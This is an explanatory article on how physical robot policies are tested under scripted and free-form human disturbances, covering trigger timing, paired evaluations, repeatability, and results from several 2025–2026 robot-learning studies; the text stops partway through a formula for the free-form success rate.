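# Scripted and free-form human perturbation in the testing of physical robot policies

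## What is a perturbation test, and what separates a scripted one from a free-form one?

A perturbation test is a trial in which someone deliberately disturbs a robot, or the objects around it, and records whether the robot still completes its task. In a scripted test, a written rule fixes the type, size and timing of the disturbance before the robot starts, while in a free-form test the tester chooses them while watching the robot. Researchers have seldom compared the two directly, so much of what we can say about them comes from related work on starting scenes, simulated robots and the general theory of measurement.

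The robot in a perturbation test usually runs on a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's state and often a written instruction into motion. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a large model of images and text. A VLA typically takes in an image, outputs a short sequence of movements called a chunk, and takes in the next image only after the robot has carried out several of those movements. In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a policy on a physical arm. It output ten steps at a time and the arm executed eight of them at ten steps a second, so the arm moved for about 0.8 seconds without using a new image.

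### Rollouts and success rates

A rollout is one run of a policy on a task, from the starting scene to success, failure or time-out. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed, but observers can disagree about which ones did. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, then set the cup down and tip it over. Two of the three researchers present called the rollout a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed success criterion beforehand and having someone other than its author score the rollouts.

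Even when the criterion for success is clear, researchers must choose how to score partial successes and how to average the results. *HiFun* (2026), a study of robot hands that use tools, scores a full success as 1 and a failure as 0, but it gives 0.5 to a few comparison runs that had reached the final contact when time ran out, so its "success rate" is an average credit. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) averages first over repeated attempts at a task, then over the tasks in a scene, and then over scenes. Suppose a robot completes all nine tasks in one scene and fails the only task in another. Pooling the tasks gives a success rate of 90 percent, while averaging by scene gives 50 percent.

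A perturbation test also needs the success rate of the same policy when nobody interferes. On the arm used by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the undisturbed policy succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 rollouts on each of its three skills. It succeeded in 9 of 20 after a jolt to the arm and 4 of 20 after a person rearranged the objects. Without the undisturbed rate, a reader could attribute the 4 of 20 to a weak policy.

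The cleanest perturbation test is a paired evaluation, which runs the same case with and without the disturbance. If Y¹ is the outcome with the disturbance and Y⁰ the outcome without it, each 1 for success and 0 for failure, the effect over N cases is the average of Y¹ − Y⁰. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for 8,000 simulated cases per policy. MolmoAct2's success rate fell from 80.3 to 66.9 percent under disturbance. That drop of 13.4 points is the net result of 1,336 cases that it completed only without the disturbance and 264 that it completed only with it.

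### Before the start and during the run

If a tester moves a cup 10 cm before a robot starts reaching for it, the policy's first image shows the cup in its new position, and the test measures whether the policy copes with a different starting layout. If the tester moves the cup halfway through the reach, the arm is already travelling towards the old position and may still have several movements queued. The policy then has to recover from a position it reached using earlier images.

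The same split applies to lighting, camera position and stray objects. Testing either kind of change is called robustness testing, and some scores combine the two. For example, the 20 perturbation trials per task in *HiFun* include both randomised object positions and displacements during the approach. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), a simulated benchmark, separates them by running each case three times: with no change, with the change in place when the affected instruction begins, and with the change introduced mid-motion. For some kinds of change, the last two runs give different results.

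Starting scenes still matter when the disturbance comes later. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting layouts. Both policies always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. If a tester moves the cup during easy starts for one policy and hard starts for another, the results will largely reflect the difference in starts. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, addresses this by testing every policy from the same five to ten layouts per task.

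### Five decisions

"Move the cup 10 cm" sounds like a complete instruction. In fact it settles only part of what a protocol has to settle.

The tester first decides what to change. In this example it is the position of the cup, but it can also be the arm, the grip, the camera or the instruction. The tester then decides when to change it, using a rule called the trigger, which can be a clock time, a fraction of a phase of the motion, or an event. Pakdamansavoji's usual trigger fires when the gripper first comes within 6 cm of the object. Zhang, Liu and colleagues set theirs at 0.30, 0.55 and 0.75 of a phase whose length they had measured on undisturbed runs.

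The size comes next, and it needs a direction as well as a distance, since moving the cup 10 cm towards the robot shortens the reach and moving it 10 cm away may put it out of range. In a simulation much like the cup example, Zhang, Liu and colleagues use a program that moves the target 12 cm in a random direction, rejecting any direction in which the target would touch something else or leave the arm's reach.

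The remaining two choices are who decides on the change and who, or what, carries it out. These are easy to confuse because in many tests one person does both. In the rearrangement test of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a program chose the moment and a person made the change. At a scheduled step, the controller froze the arm and prompted an operator, who moved all three objects on the table by hand and then released the robot. Conversely, a tester could decide on impulse when to fire a mechanical impactor, a device that delivers a set blow.

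A test can also be scripted when its perturbations are random. Zhang, Liu and colleagues jolted the physical arm by moving each joint by a random amount in a random direction, within limits, then recorded the draw and replayed it on the matching run. The test was scripted because the rule that produced the jolts existed before the rollout, even though nobody knew the jolts themselves in advance.

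### The range between the two

Few real protocols sit at either extreme. Applied to the cup, the five decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Scripted | "Move it once during the grasp" | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The cup's position | The cup's position | Whatever the tester picks: cup, arm, tray |
| When | Gripper first within 6 cm of the cup | Any moment in the grasp | Whenever the tester likes |
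| How much | 10 cm to the robot's left | About 10 cm, any direction | The tester's judgement |
| Who decides | The author of the rule | The author for type and number, the tester for the rest | The tester |
| Who or what carries it out | A motorised slide, or a hand along a marked line | A hand | A hand |

Many published tests fall in the middle column. In a handover experiment in *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025), a person holding a cardboard box moved it at random once the robot was near and its gripper control had switched on, so a rule set the timing but not the motion. The robot still grasped the box in all 20 runs. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), a study of how VLAs recover from failures, describes shifting the target object on a real table within bounds that keep it in the workspace, visible and reachable. If a rule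 sets only such bounds, whoever moves the object chooses the exact distance and direction.

*Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) formalises a related distinction between open-loop tests, in which the tester's actions form a sequence that does not depend on how the run unfolds, and feedback tests, in which each action is a function of the current state, u(t) = π(s(t)). Moving the cup at three seconds is open-loop and moving it when the gripper comes within 6 cm is feedback, but both are scripted. A free-form tester also responds to the state, but nobody has written π down, and it may change with the tester's mood or with what happened in the previous run. A protocol is therefore scripted if its rule is written down before the rollout, whether or not the rule refers to the robot's behaviour.

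### The assigned and the realised perturbation

When a robot is perturbed during a test, the scene at that moment depends partly on the policy's earlier actions, so the same written rule produces different physical events for different policies. Image classifiers, by contrast, can all be tested on the same photograph. The assigned perturbation is what the protocol prescribed, and the realised perturbation is what physically happened in the rollout.

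Perturbing two policies at the same time step can catch them at different stages of a task because one is faster. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues timed three policies on a simulated pushing task, the fastest undisturbed success took 61 control steps for π0 and 42 for GR00T N1.7. A perturbation at step 30 would catch π0 about halfway through and GR00T N1.7 about 70 percent of the way through. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead use a fractional trigger, which fires at 0.55 of each policy's fastest undisturbed success. That is step 33 for π0 and step 23 for GR00T N1.7, so both are perturbed at roughly the same stage of the task.

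Event triggers don't depend on the clock, but the event may never occur. If a policy fumbles early and its gripper never comes near the cup, the cup never moves. In Pakdamansavoji's benchmark, each case fixes the rule, the size variant and a random seed, and the software then computes the concrete change from each policy's own undisturbed run. The change took place in only 45 to 81 percent of the main cases, depending on the policy. The rest were either "unreached", because the run never met the trigger condition, or "unrealizable", because the change failed a check, such as whether the task remained feasible. LIBERO-MAX uses the same kind of proximity trigger on shorter tasks, and the share of cases that reached the event and then gave the policy a fresh observation ranged from 87.7 to 96.6 percent.

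Testers have to decide how to treat cases where the planned perturbation never happened. Pakdamansavoji scores them by their undisturbed outcome, which dilutes the measured effect. A block slipping from the gripper lowered policies' scores by an average of 1.6 points over all assigned cases and 4.9 points over the cases where it occurred, since the gripper held a block at the right moment in only 11 to 26 of 49 cases per policy. Dropping the cases without a slip gives the larger, more intuitive figure, but each policy's behaviour then determines which cases it is judged on, so two policies may no longer face the same test. Reporting both figures, along with the share of cases where the perturbation occurred, seems the least bad option.

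Perturbations on physical robots can also go differently than planned. A person trying to move a cup 10 cm may move it 9 cm or tip it. In experiments by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, one jolt passed the program's safety checks but drove the arm into clutter on the table, which ended the run.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability are often used interchangeably. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the Association for Computing Machinery announced that it was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match the usage of other sciences. The terms are more stable in metrology, the science of measurement. In its entry *repeatability condition of measurement*, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) applies repeatability to measurements made over a short time with the same procedure, operators,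 equipment, operating conditions and location. Reproducibility concerns measurements made with different locations, operators and equipment, and JCGM adds that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not.

In the cup test, repeatability can refer to the displacement or to the result. The displacement is repeatable if the same tester, using the same equipment, moves the cup 10 cm in the same direction each time. As for the result, if a policy truly succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 rollouts has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so 8 successes on Monday and 12 on Tuesday need not mean that anything changed. Sometimes, though, something has changed. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policies went from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in 8, from the same starting layouts, after the laboratory was reorganised.

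Repeatability depends on the robot as well as the written procedure. Weng and colleagues ran the same adapted industrial positioning test three times on a UR10e robot arm and three times on a G1 humanoid. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 mm, with almost no variation between trials, while the humanoid's averages differed substantially from trial to trial. ISO (1994) notes in its standard on the accuracy of measurement methods that results from different operators or equipment also usually vary more than those of one operator using the same equipment over a short time.

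Two results are comparable if they measure the same thing. In metrology, this means that they trace back to the same reference. JCGM's *metrological comparability of measurement results* gives the example of the distance to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London, which are comparable because both trace back to the metre. Robot success rates have no such shared reference, so two of them are comparable only if they estimate success on the same task under the same population of disturbances.

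A test can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a tester slides the cup along a taped line, to within a few millimetres every time, but reports only that "we moved the cup 10 cm". The test is repeatable, but a second laboratory may push the cup away from the robot instead of sideways and get a different success rate. If the report specifies 10 cm to the left, three seconds after the start, both laboratories may get matching results for a fast policy and for a slow one. The results are then reproducible, but at three seconds the robot running the fast policy already has its fingers around the cup, while the one running the slow policy has barely started moving. Someone who cares about speed might accept that comparison, but it doesn't show which policy copes better with a late change.

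A free-form test can also compare two policies even though its perturbations can't be repeated exactly. One tester improvises against both policies in alternation, without knowing which is running. Both policies then face the same tester's habits, so a large difference between their success rates is informative. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend this kind of blind testing for policy evaluation in general. Blinding only partly prevents bias, because a tester who reacts to the robot may still treat a hesitant policy differently from a brisk one.

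Gläßer and colleagues compared two different robots in two laboratories on shelf layouts drawn at random from one distribution. Anyone can rebuild a given layout exactly from its seed, a number given to the generator, but the two robots need not face the same layouts for their averages to be comparable. The layouts were starting scenes, so the argument applies to disturbances only by analogy. Two laboratories could each draw their own directions and moments for moving the cup, provided that both drew them from the same written distribution, which an improvising tester does not have.

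## How is a scripted perturbation carried out on a real robot?

Someone has to work out from the written rule when the disturbance should happen, deliver it without breaking the robot, and deliver it again in the other run of a pair. Zhang and colleagues describe each of these steps for their physical arm in *Imagining Recovery*.

The experiment tests a recovery method called CoRe (Counterfactual Realignment). CoRe monitors the policy's internal activations and interrupts the policy when they drift from the pattern of successful runs. It then predicts how the policy would have continued from an earlier, normal moment of the run. It moves the arm to a point on that predicted path, puts back any displaced object that would get in the way, and lets the policy resume. Each pair has one run with CoRe and one with the same policy alone, and the operator or the controller disturbs both runs.

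The robot is an xArm6, a six-jointed arm with a two-finger gripper, bolted to a table. One camera views the table from the front left and another is mounted on the wrist. The objects are a tennis ball, a red box and a blue gum bottle, with two plates as destinations. The policy is π0.5, a VLA that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of three skills: picking, placing and pushing. None of the demonstrations contains a disturbance.

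### Setting the moment

The controller's step counter is used to time the disturbances. Zhang and colleagues take the length of a phase from the fastest undisturbed run of each skill, which they measure on the physical arm instead of reusing their simulation values. They place disturbances at 0.30, 0.55 and 0.75 of that length. If the fastest undisturbed pick took 60 steps, or six seconds, the disturbances would come at steps 18, 33 and 45.

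Timing the disturbance by the fastest run instead of the average guards against disturbing the robot after it has finished. It also means that slower runs are disturbed at an earlier stage of the task. A run that would have taken 90 steps is only halfway through at step 45, although the schedule labels that moment "deep". The fastest time depends on the number of clean runs, because 100 runs are more likely to include a very fast one than the 20 that Zhang and colleagues use in simulation. Laboratories that want the same schedule therefore need to do the same number of clean runs.

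Each condition has 20 pairs, with seven at the first moment, seven at the second and six at the third. The moments are spread across the table layouts so that the late disturbances don't all fall on one layout, such as the hardest.

Of the other triggers, a plain clock time needs no clean runs, while an event trigger needs sensing. To fire when the gripper comes within 6 cm of a cup, for example, the controller must have the cup's position. A simulator supplies it exactly. On the xArm6, one model finds each object in the camera image from a text description, a second model traces its outline, and the depth reading turns the outline into a position. An error in any of these steps shifts the trigger, and the arm can block the camera's view of the object just as the gripper gets close. The gripper's width is simpler to measure and shows whether the fingers have closed on something, but only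 after contact.

In simulation, where positions are readily available, Zhang and colleagues combine the types of trigger. They schedule a displacement by phase, but if the tool comes within 6 cm of the target before the scheduled step, the displacement happens immediately, so that it always precedes contact. To make the robot drop an object, they start counting steps once the object has risen 1 cm, then open the gripper after a fraction of the shortest carry time from the clean runs. On the physical arm, they use only the step counter.

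Disturbances scheduled by step count also differ in how soon the policy can respond to them. The physical arm carries out eight commands for every new image, so in the 60-step example the policy would receive images at steps 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48. If the controller finishes its queue, six old commands would remain after a disturbance at step 18, seven after one at step 33, and three after one at step 45. The arm would move for 0.3 to 0.7 seconds based on an image from before the disturbance. Logging the position in the queue is easy and lets a reader check whether this delay matters.

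### Jolting the arm

In the first physical disturbance, which Zhang and colleagues call an arm collision, nothing hits the arm; the controller moves it abruptly off its path. For each of the six joints, a program draws a rotation between 0.12 and 0.32 radians (about 7 to 18 degrees) and a random direction. At a single joint, a rotation in this range moves a tool half a metre away by about 6 to 16 cm. The program then scales down the rotations of the base joint and two wrist joints by fixed weights. The base joint would otherwise sweep the arm out of the workspace, and the two wrist joints are near a singularity, a posture in which a small movement of the tool can require a very large movement of the joints.

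Before the arm moves, the program computes where a randomly drawn jolt would leave the tool. It accepts the jolt only if the tool would be at least 10 cm above the table and at least 3 cm inside the workspace boundary, with every joint clear of its limits. Otherwise it draws another jolt with slightly smaller rotations.

These checks make the jolt safer, but they also change what it tests. If the jolt is due when the gripper is 4 cm above the table, about to close on the tennis ball, only draws that lift the tool by at least 6 cm can pass. This rules out a sideways knock at table height, which a passing elbow might well cause. Early in the reach, when the gripper is still high, jolts in many more directions can pass. The jolts at 0.30 and 0.75 of the phase may therefore differ in direction and size as well as in timing. To compare the two moments, a reader needs the list of accepted jolts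 as well as the range from which the program drew them.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues apply a random burst of torque to the joints for five steps and keep it only if no loose object has moved more than 15 cm or turned more than 20 degrees. Otherwise, the simulator returns to a saved state and tries another burst, up to eight times. A physical arm cannot return to a saved state, so its checks have to come before the perturbation. They cover the tool's final position but not everything the arm might touch on the way, so an accepted perturbation could still drive the arm into clutter.

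Driving the jolt through the robot's own motors needs no extra equipment, and the controller can issue the same command every time. But this method leaves out much of what happens in a real collision. A person who bumps the arm pushes against the motors, may knock something out of the gripper, and may appear in the camera image. The jolt tests only whether the policy can continue from a posture that its own commands did not produce.

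Replaying the recorded jolt makes the assigned perturbation identical in both runs of a pair, but the realised perturbations can still differ slightly. π0.5 generates its actions with some randomness, so at step 33 of the second run the arm may be in a slightly different place, and the same rotations would then end in a different place. The safety checks were also based on the first run's posture. Logging the joint angles just before and after the jolt in both runs would show how closely the disturbances matched. Zhang and colleagues do the two runs of a pair back to back, so that drift in lighting or camera calibration affects both about equally.

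### Rearranging the table by hand

In the second physical test, the operator moves all three objects while the controller holds the arm at its last commanded position. Once the operator releases the robot, the controller discards its stored object positions, reads the cameras again and returns control to the policy.

Moving all three objects makes the test harder for CoRe. If the operator moved only the target, CoRe could undo the change with a single pick-and-place. With three displaced objects, it has to work out which ones to put back. On average it put back 1.15 objects per recovery and left the others where they were.

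Freezing the arm while the operator moves the objects keeps the operator's speed from affecting the result. If the arm kept moving, a slow operator might still be holding the ball when the gripper arrived, and a fast one might finish before the next image. The operator's hand would also block the camera part of the time and be close to a moving arm. With the arm frozen, the run resumes once the objects are in place, whether that takes two seconds or ten.

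The drawback is that the scene no longer changes while the robot moves. The policy resumes after the cameras have recorded the new layout, so the disturbance resembles a new starting scene with the arm already halfway through a reach. This makes the policy's 16 failures in 20 runs more informative, because slow reactions can hardly explain them. In those runs, the policy had an up-to-date view of the table and still could not finish from an unfamiliar combination of posture and layout. The test does not measure how it would have coped with a ball that rolled away during the reach.

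CoRe also benefits because the operator leaves the objects alone while it plans and carries out a recovery. Across all the physical conditions, it took a median of 9.7 seconds to plan a recovery and another 8.8 seconds to move the arm and any objects. Someone who kept moving things during that time, as a child at the table might, would present a different problem.

The pause is itself a change that the undisturbed comparison runs lack. A simple control would be to freeze the arm and release it without moving anything. If the policy succeeded as often as it did without the pause, the experimenters could attribute failures in the perturbed runs to the rearrangement alone. A policy that acts only on current images will probably pass this check, but one that keeps a memory of the run might not.

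Manual placement is the least controlled part of the pairing. Both runs of a pair use the same objects in roughly the same layout, but the operator places them by eye, so the second run may have the ball 3 cm closer to the plate, or the bottle turned so that the gripper fits it less well. The operator can also know which run uses CoRe, and could favour one without meaning to. Generating the new positions from a random seed and marking them on the table would reduce the differences in placement, and a motorised slide would reduce them further.

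The data contain one rough check on what the operator did. CoRe counts an object as displaced if it lies more than 3 cm across the table, or more than 0.5 cm in height, from where the predicted continuation needs it, or if it has turned by more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). On average, 2.77 of the three objects met this test in each recovery. So the operator moved every object, as the protocol required, but occasionally a moved object still counted as being in the right place. The distance each object was out of position would show much better than this count how closely the two runs of a pair matched.

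### Results of the two physical tests

| | Policy alone | Policy with CoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Successes after a jolt to the arm | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Successes after rearrangement | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Collisions or emergency stops, all five conditions | 21 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The policy was competent, succeeding in 19 or 20 of 20 undisturbed runs. Each pair matches a disturbed run with CoRe to a disturbed run without it, so the undisturbed runs are not part of the pairing. The design therefore measures the benefit of CoRe better than the harm from a jolt, although the drop to 9 successes after a jolt is large enough to leave little doubt that jolts hurt performance.

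The value of pairing depends on reporting how the pairs split, but Zhang and colleagues give just the totals. Evidence about which version is better comes only from pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. In the jolt test, CoRe failed three times, so it did worse than the other version in at most three pairs. If it did worse in none, the split is 8 to 0, and a fair coin would produce a result at least that lopsided in less than 1 percent of cases. If it did worse in three, the split is 11 to 3, and the figure rises to almost 6 percent. The totals are therefore compatible with either strong or borderline evidence. In the rearrangement test, the split must be either 15 to 0 or 16 to 1, and chance would produce a result at least that lopsided in far less than 0.1 percent of cases.

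That second gap is also too wide for placement errors of a few centimetres to explain. If CoRe had succeeded in 7 runs and the policy alone in 4, the coarse matching would have been a serious objection.

The controller logs each collision or stop with its cause, and the operator confirms it at the end of the run, so a run that ended dangerously cannot count as a success. The same limits on speed, workspace and height above the table apply with and without CoRe. However, the 21 and 5 unsafe endings cover all 100 pairs. In 60 of those pairs, the disturbance was a change of instruction mid-task, after which the policy succeeded 8 times alone and 54 times with CoRe. Zhang and colleagues do not break the unsafe endings down by condition, so we can't tell how many followed a jolt or a rearrangement.

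Emergency stops also depend on the operator's judgement. A nervous operator will stop a run that a calmer one would let continue, and a stopped run cannot succeed. Even a scripted test therefore has a free-form element, which could bias a comparison if the operator knows which version is running. Reporting collisions and operator stops separately would help, since a collision is easier than a stop for others to verify from the log.

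### How other tests script the human hand

Several other projects from 2026 disturb physical robots with simpler protocols. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg et al., 2026) tests SPARK, in which a language model writes a plan as a series of named steps and the robot looks up each object's position only when it reaches the step that needs it. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) tests Pigey, in which a vision-language model chooses among existing robot skills, checks the result of each one and tries again after a failure. *Back to the Familiar Future* also tests its recovery method under disturbances on hardware, and *HiFun* does the same with its robot hands.

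| Test | What the protocol fixes | What it leaves open | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues, UR10e arm | The move comes after the robot has its plan and covers at most about 70 cm | Whether to move the object, its destination or both; distance, direction and exact moment | 10 on each of 4 tasks |
| Galanti and colleagues, Franka arm | The object, the event and the condition for success | Distance, direction, and the exact moment within the event | 5 on each of 4 tasks, for each system |
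| *Back to the Familiar Future* | Two types, a shift of the gripper and a shift of the target; the task must stay feasible | The exact shift within those limits | 90 in total, over 3 tasks |
| *HiFun* | The types for each task, the phase of the motion and the number of trials | Size and exact moment of the displacements | 20 on each of 6 tasks |

Testers can easily fix the size of a displacement in simulation, but they seldom do so with a real robot. In their simulated tests, Grant and colleagues slide the target 2, 5 or 10 cm in one of eight compass directions. The slide takes 40 simulator steps, so the object is still moving while the robot acts. The slide begins before the first movement, halfway through the first approach, or just before the gripper closes. The task and trial number determine the direction, so every version of the system faces the same sequence.

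On the UR10e, a person moves objects by hand, with no set distance. The robot's own cameras detected 66 moves in 40 trials, and the median size ranged from 18 cm to 33 cm depending on the task. A typical move by hand was two or three times as long as the largest scripted one. Yet the robot succeeded in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 77 of 80 when nobody moved anything. In simulation, the version with all its recovery mechanisms succeeded in 123 of 150 trials without displacement and in 107 with a displacement of 10 cm.

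These figures come from different robots and tasks, but the timing of the move may explain much of the difference. SPARK detects each object again before the step that names it, so a 50 cm move that ends before that detection has almost no effect, while a 5 cm move just before the gripper closes can ruin the grasp. In the simulated protocol, a third of the trials include a move just before the gripper closes. In the physical protocol, the operator chooses when to move the object and may rarely have chosen that moment. The 38 successes show that the robot can handle long moves at the moments the operator picked, which is useful but weaker evidence than showing that it can handle moves of up to 70 cm whenever they occur.

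The count of moves is also limited because it comes from the system under test, so it omits any move the robot missed. In both failed trials, the depth reading for a moved metal spoon was 7 to 9 cm too high, and the gripper closed above the spoon. An independent camera would have recorded these disturbances more reliably than the robot did.

Galanti and colleagues describe in words when the tester should intervene. The entry for one task is "tape relocated mid-reach". In others, the tester removes a container when the gripper touches it, drops an item onto an empty plate while the robot is bringing a doll to it, or moves a bowl after the robot has released the doll. The tester takes the place of an event trigger, watching the robot and acting on a cue. Some cues are much more precise than others. Contact with a container is a single moment, while a reach can take a second or more, and moving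 the tape early in the reach leaves the robot more time to adjust than moving it late.

Pigey succeeded in 18 of 20 of these trials. The VLA it draws on, π0.5, succeeded in 2 of 20 when it received the instruction directly, and a planner that computes its whole motion in advance succeeded in none. These gaps are so wide that loose timing is unlikely to change the ranking. The planner cannot respond to any movement of the tape after it has computed its path. But with five trials per task, 5 of 5 on one event and 4 of 5 on another do not show that the first is easier.

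Galanti, Shah and Dao specify more carefully what counts as success after each disturbance. Once the tester has taken the container away, the robot must grasp another one. Once the plate is full, it must put the doll in an empty bowl. If the script included only the instruction "remove the container on contact", the scorer would have to decide whether grasping a different container was a recovery or a mistake.

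A disturbance can also undo the robot's progress without moving anything very far. In one task from *HiFun*, the robot hand loosens a drill's chuck, the part that grips the bit, and removes the bit. The perturbation is that a person tightens the chuck again, so the hand has to repeat the loosening. The protocol doesn't specify how hard the person tightens it, which presumably affects how difficult the second attempt is. The system succeeded in 20 of 20 perturbation trials on four of its six tasks and in 18 of 20 on the other two. Some trials on each task only varied the starting position, so fewer than 20 trials per task involved an interruption.

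Shifting the gripper is easier to script than shifting an object, because the controller can command it just as it commands the jolt on the xArm6. *Back to the Familiar Future* includes both kinds of shift in its physical trials. The paper's recovery method succeeded in 61.1 percent of the 90 trials after some tuning on real data, and in 55.6 percent without that tuning. Chance alone could produce this difference of five runs, even if the shifts did not vary.

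The simulated version of the same test controls the disturbance much more tightly. It shifts the gripper by 4 to 10 cm, shifts an object by 1 to 6 cm, or tips an object onto its side, and every method faces the same case at the same moment. Any scripted trigger can create a problem, however, because the test software records exactly when the disturbance happened and can pass that time to the method being tested. The main comparison does this, so the recovery method starts its recovery at the right point. With the time supplied, the method succeeded in 74.0 percent of cases, against 56.3 percent for the policy without the recovery method. When the method had to detect the disturbance from the robot's own motion, it succeeded in 64.4 percent, which cut its gain over the policy from 17.7 points to 8.1.

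The same kind of leak is easy to create on a physical robot, where one controller often both runs the policy and triggers the disturbance. In the xArm6 rearrangement test, CoRe has its own monitor for detecting trouble, but the controller clears its stored object positions and rereads the cameras because it prompted the operator. A robot in a kitchen would have no such cue. A laboratory that wants to test detection as well as recovery should keep the trigger in a separate program and send the policy only the usual camera images and joint readings.

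## What can be learned from a tester who interferes freely?

When a person tugs at a towel that a robot is folding, the robot can detect the tug only through its own sensors. This avoids a problem with scripted triggers, which can leak the timing of a disturbance to the controller. But the force of the tug is unknown unless someone measures it.

### People against robots

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for several kinds of human interference. Its method trains a policy to imitate human demonstrations, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises on the physical robot and is rewarded for completing the task. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 undisturbed evaluation runs across eight tasks. People then interfered with four of the tasks.

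In towel folding, two arms pick up a crumpled towel, flatten it and fold it twice. In unscrewing, a robot hand turns a nut off an upright bolt and puts it on a plate. In Push-T, an arm slides a T-shaped block into a slot that leaves 3 mm of clearance on each side. In box folding, two arms fold a flat paperboard blank into a box.

| Task | What the person did | Success when undisturbed | Success when disturbed |
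|---|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, first grasp | Pulled the towel or dragged it sideways | 300 of 300 | 90 percent |
| Towel folding, just before the folds | Pulled the towel or dragged it sideways | 300 of 300 | 90 percent |
| Unscrewing | Turned against the robot for up to 4 seconds | 100 of 100 | 100 percent |
| Push-T | Dragged the block several times | 100 of 100 | 100 percent |
| Box folding | Dragged, pushed and tapped the board | 100 of 100 | 100 percent |

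The counts from undisturbed trials combine two versions of each final policy, one of which computes its actions faster. The protocol is partly scripted, because Lei and colleagues specify the type of interference and usually the stage, and the tester chooses the rest.

Lei and colleagues don't report the force of the pulls, the distance of the drags, the torque of the turning, or the number of drags or taps in runs that include several. The only magnitude they report is the 4 seconds of turning, and a video on the project page, *RL 100*, is labeled "over 5 seconds". The video may come from a separate demonstration, but someone repeating the test would not know which duration to use.

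The disturbed runs also have no trial counts, which makes the 90 percent figures hard to interpret. If 90 percent means 9 of 10 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56 percent to almost 100 percent. If it means 45 of 50, the interval is 78 to 97 percent. Lei and colleagues report a 96 percent average across the five conditions, but that figure depends on which conditions are included. Without box folding, which appears as a new task on *RL-100*, a page of extra videos for the first round of peer review, the average would be 95 percent.

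These figures are good evidence that the policies can recover from some human interference, but they don't show how much. They also don't show that reinforcement learning made the policies robust, since Lei and colleagues report no disturbed runs for the policies trained only by imitation.

Some of the robustness may come from varied starting scenes. In Push-T, the block can start at any angle and anywhere in an area of 55 by 60 cm, so a person who drags it away mostly gives the robot another layout like those it was trained on. Adding unfamiliar objects to the workspace lowered success on the same task to 80 percent, even though it seems a gentler change than dragging the block.

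In *ARSTAG*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2026) exclude free interference from their success rates. ARSTAG uses language models to build a simulated scene from one photograph and generate training demonstrations in it. Li and colleagues tested the resulting policies on a two-armed robot, with 40 trials for each combination of task and policy. In separate recordings, an operator moves the target during a run. In one, the operator moves a cone while an arm is reaching for it, and the robot withdraws that arm and picks up the cone with the other. Others show the robot recovering when the target is a brick or a screw.

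Li and colleagues describe these as selected recordings. A selected recording proves that the policy can recover, but it is very weak evidence of how often it does. A policy that recovers one time in five has an 89 percent chance of producing at least one good video in ten attempts.

Li and colleagues use a scripted simulation to measure how often a policy recovers after the robot misses its grasp and the object then moves. A policy trained with simulated delays and disturbances succeeded in 75 percent of 40 layouts, compared with 40 percent for one trained without them. Both succeeded in 82.5 percent of undisturbed runs.

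### Why let the tester improvise?

Human testers can recognise moments that are hard to define for a sensor. The hardest part of the unscrewing task comes when the nut clears the last thread and the robot has to stop turning and pinch it. The visible cue is a slight tilt of the nut. Lei and colleagues had a person interfere at this point as well as during the turning. Scripting the same disturbance would require a program that reliably detects the tilt.

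A person can also respond to what the robot seems about to do. Abolghasemi, Mazaheri and colleagues (*Pay attention!*, 2018) disturbed an inexpensive arm by pushing an object away just as the arm was about to pick it up, or by pulling the object out of the gripper after a successful grasp. A distance trigger could approximate the push, but the arm had no sensor that would reveal a successful grasp, apart from a camera above the table, whereas the tester could see that the arm had the object.

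Free interference can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to score. One of the policies in *Pay attention!* usually moved its empty gripper through the rest of the task after losing the object. More encouragingly, the robot in the cone recording switched arms. A scripted test that scored only whether the first arm followed the cone to its new position would have counted that run as a failure.

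Unpredictable testers are also harder to prepare for. Capito, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* that an intelligent driving policy can easily game a road test in which another car performs a fixed manoeuvre whatever the tested car does. If a benchmark always moved the cup 10 cm to the left at the same point in the reach, a developer could likewise train on exactly that move. The policy would score well and might still fail when the cup moved to the right. Randomising the direction would fix this particular problem, but any written rule leaves out some disturbances that a person can try.

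Testers who interfere freely still have habits, which are hard to list afterwards. If 50 improvised runs produce no failure, the policy may be robust, or the tester may never have thought of the disturbance that would have made it fail. Interpreting a lack of failures requires a record of everything the tester might have done, although a tester can discover a failure without one. Turning a discovered failure into a test that others can run takes further work.

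### What the success rate estimates

The success rate from a free-form test depends on the tester as well as the policy. Let h be everything that has happened in a run up to the disturbance, and let d be the disturbance. Write q(d | h) for the probability that the tester responds to h with d, and s(h, d) for the policy's chance of succeeding afterwards. If the tester disturbs each run once, the expected success rate is

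R = Σ P(h) · q(d | h) · s(h, d),

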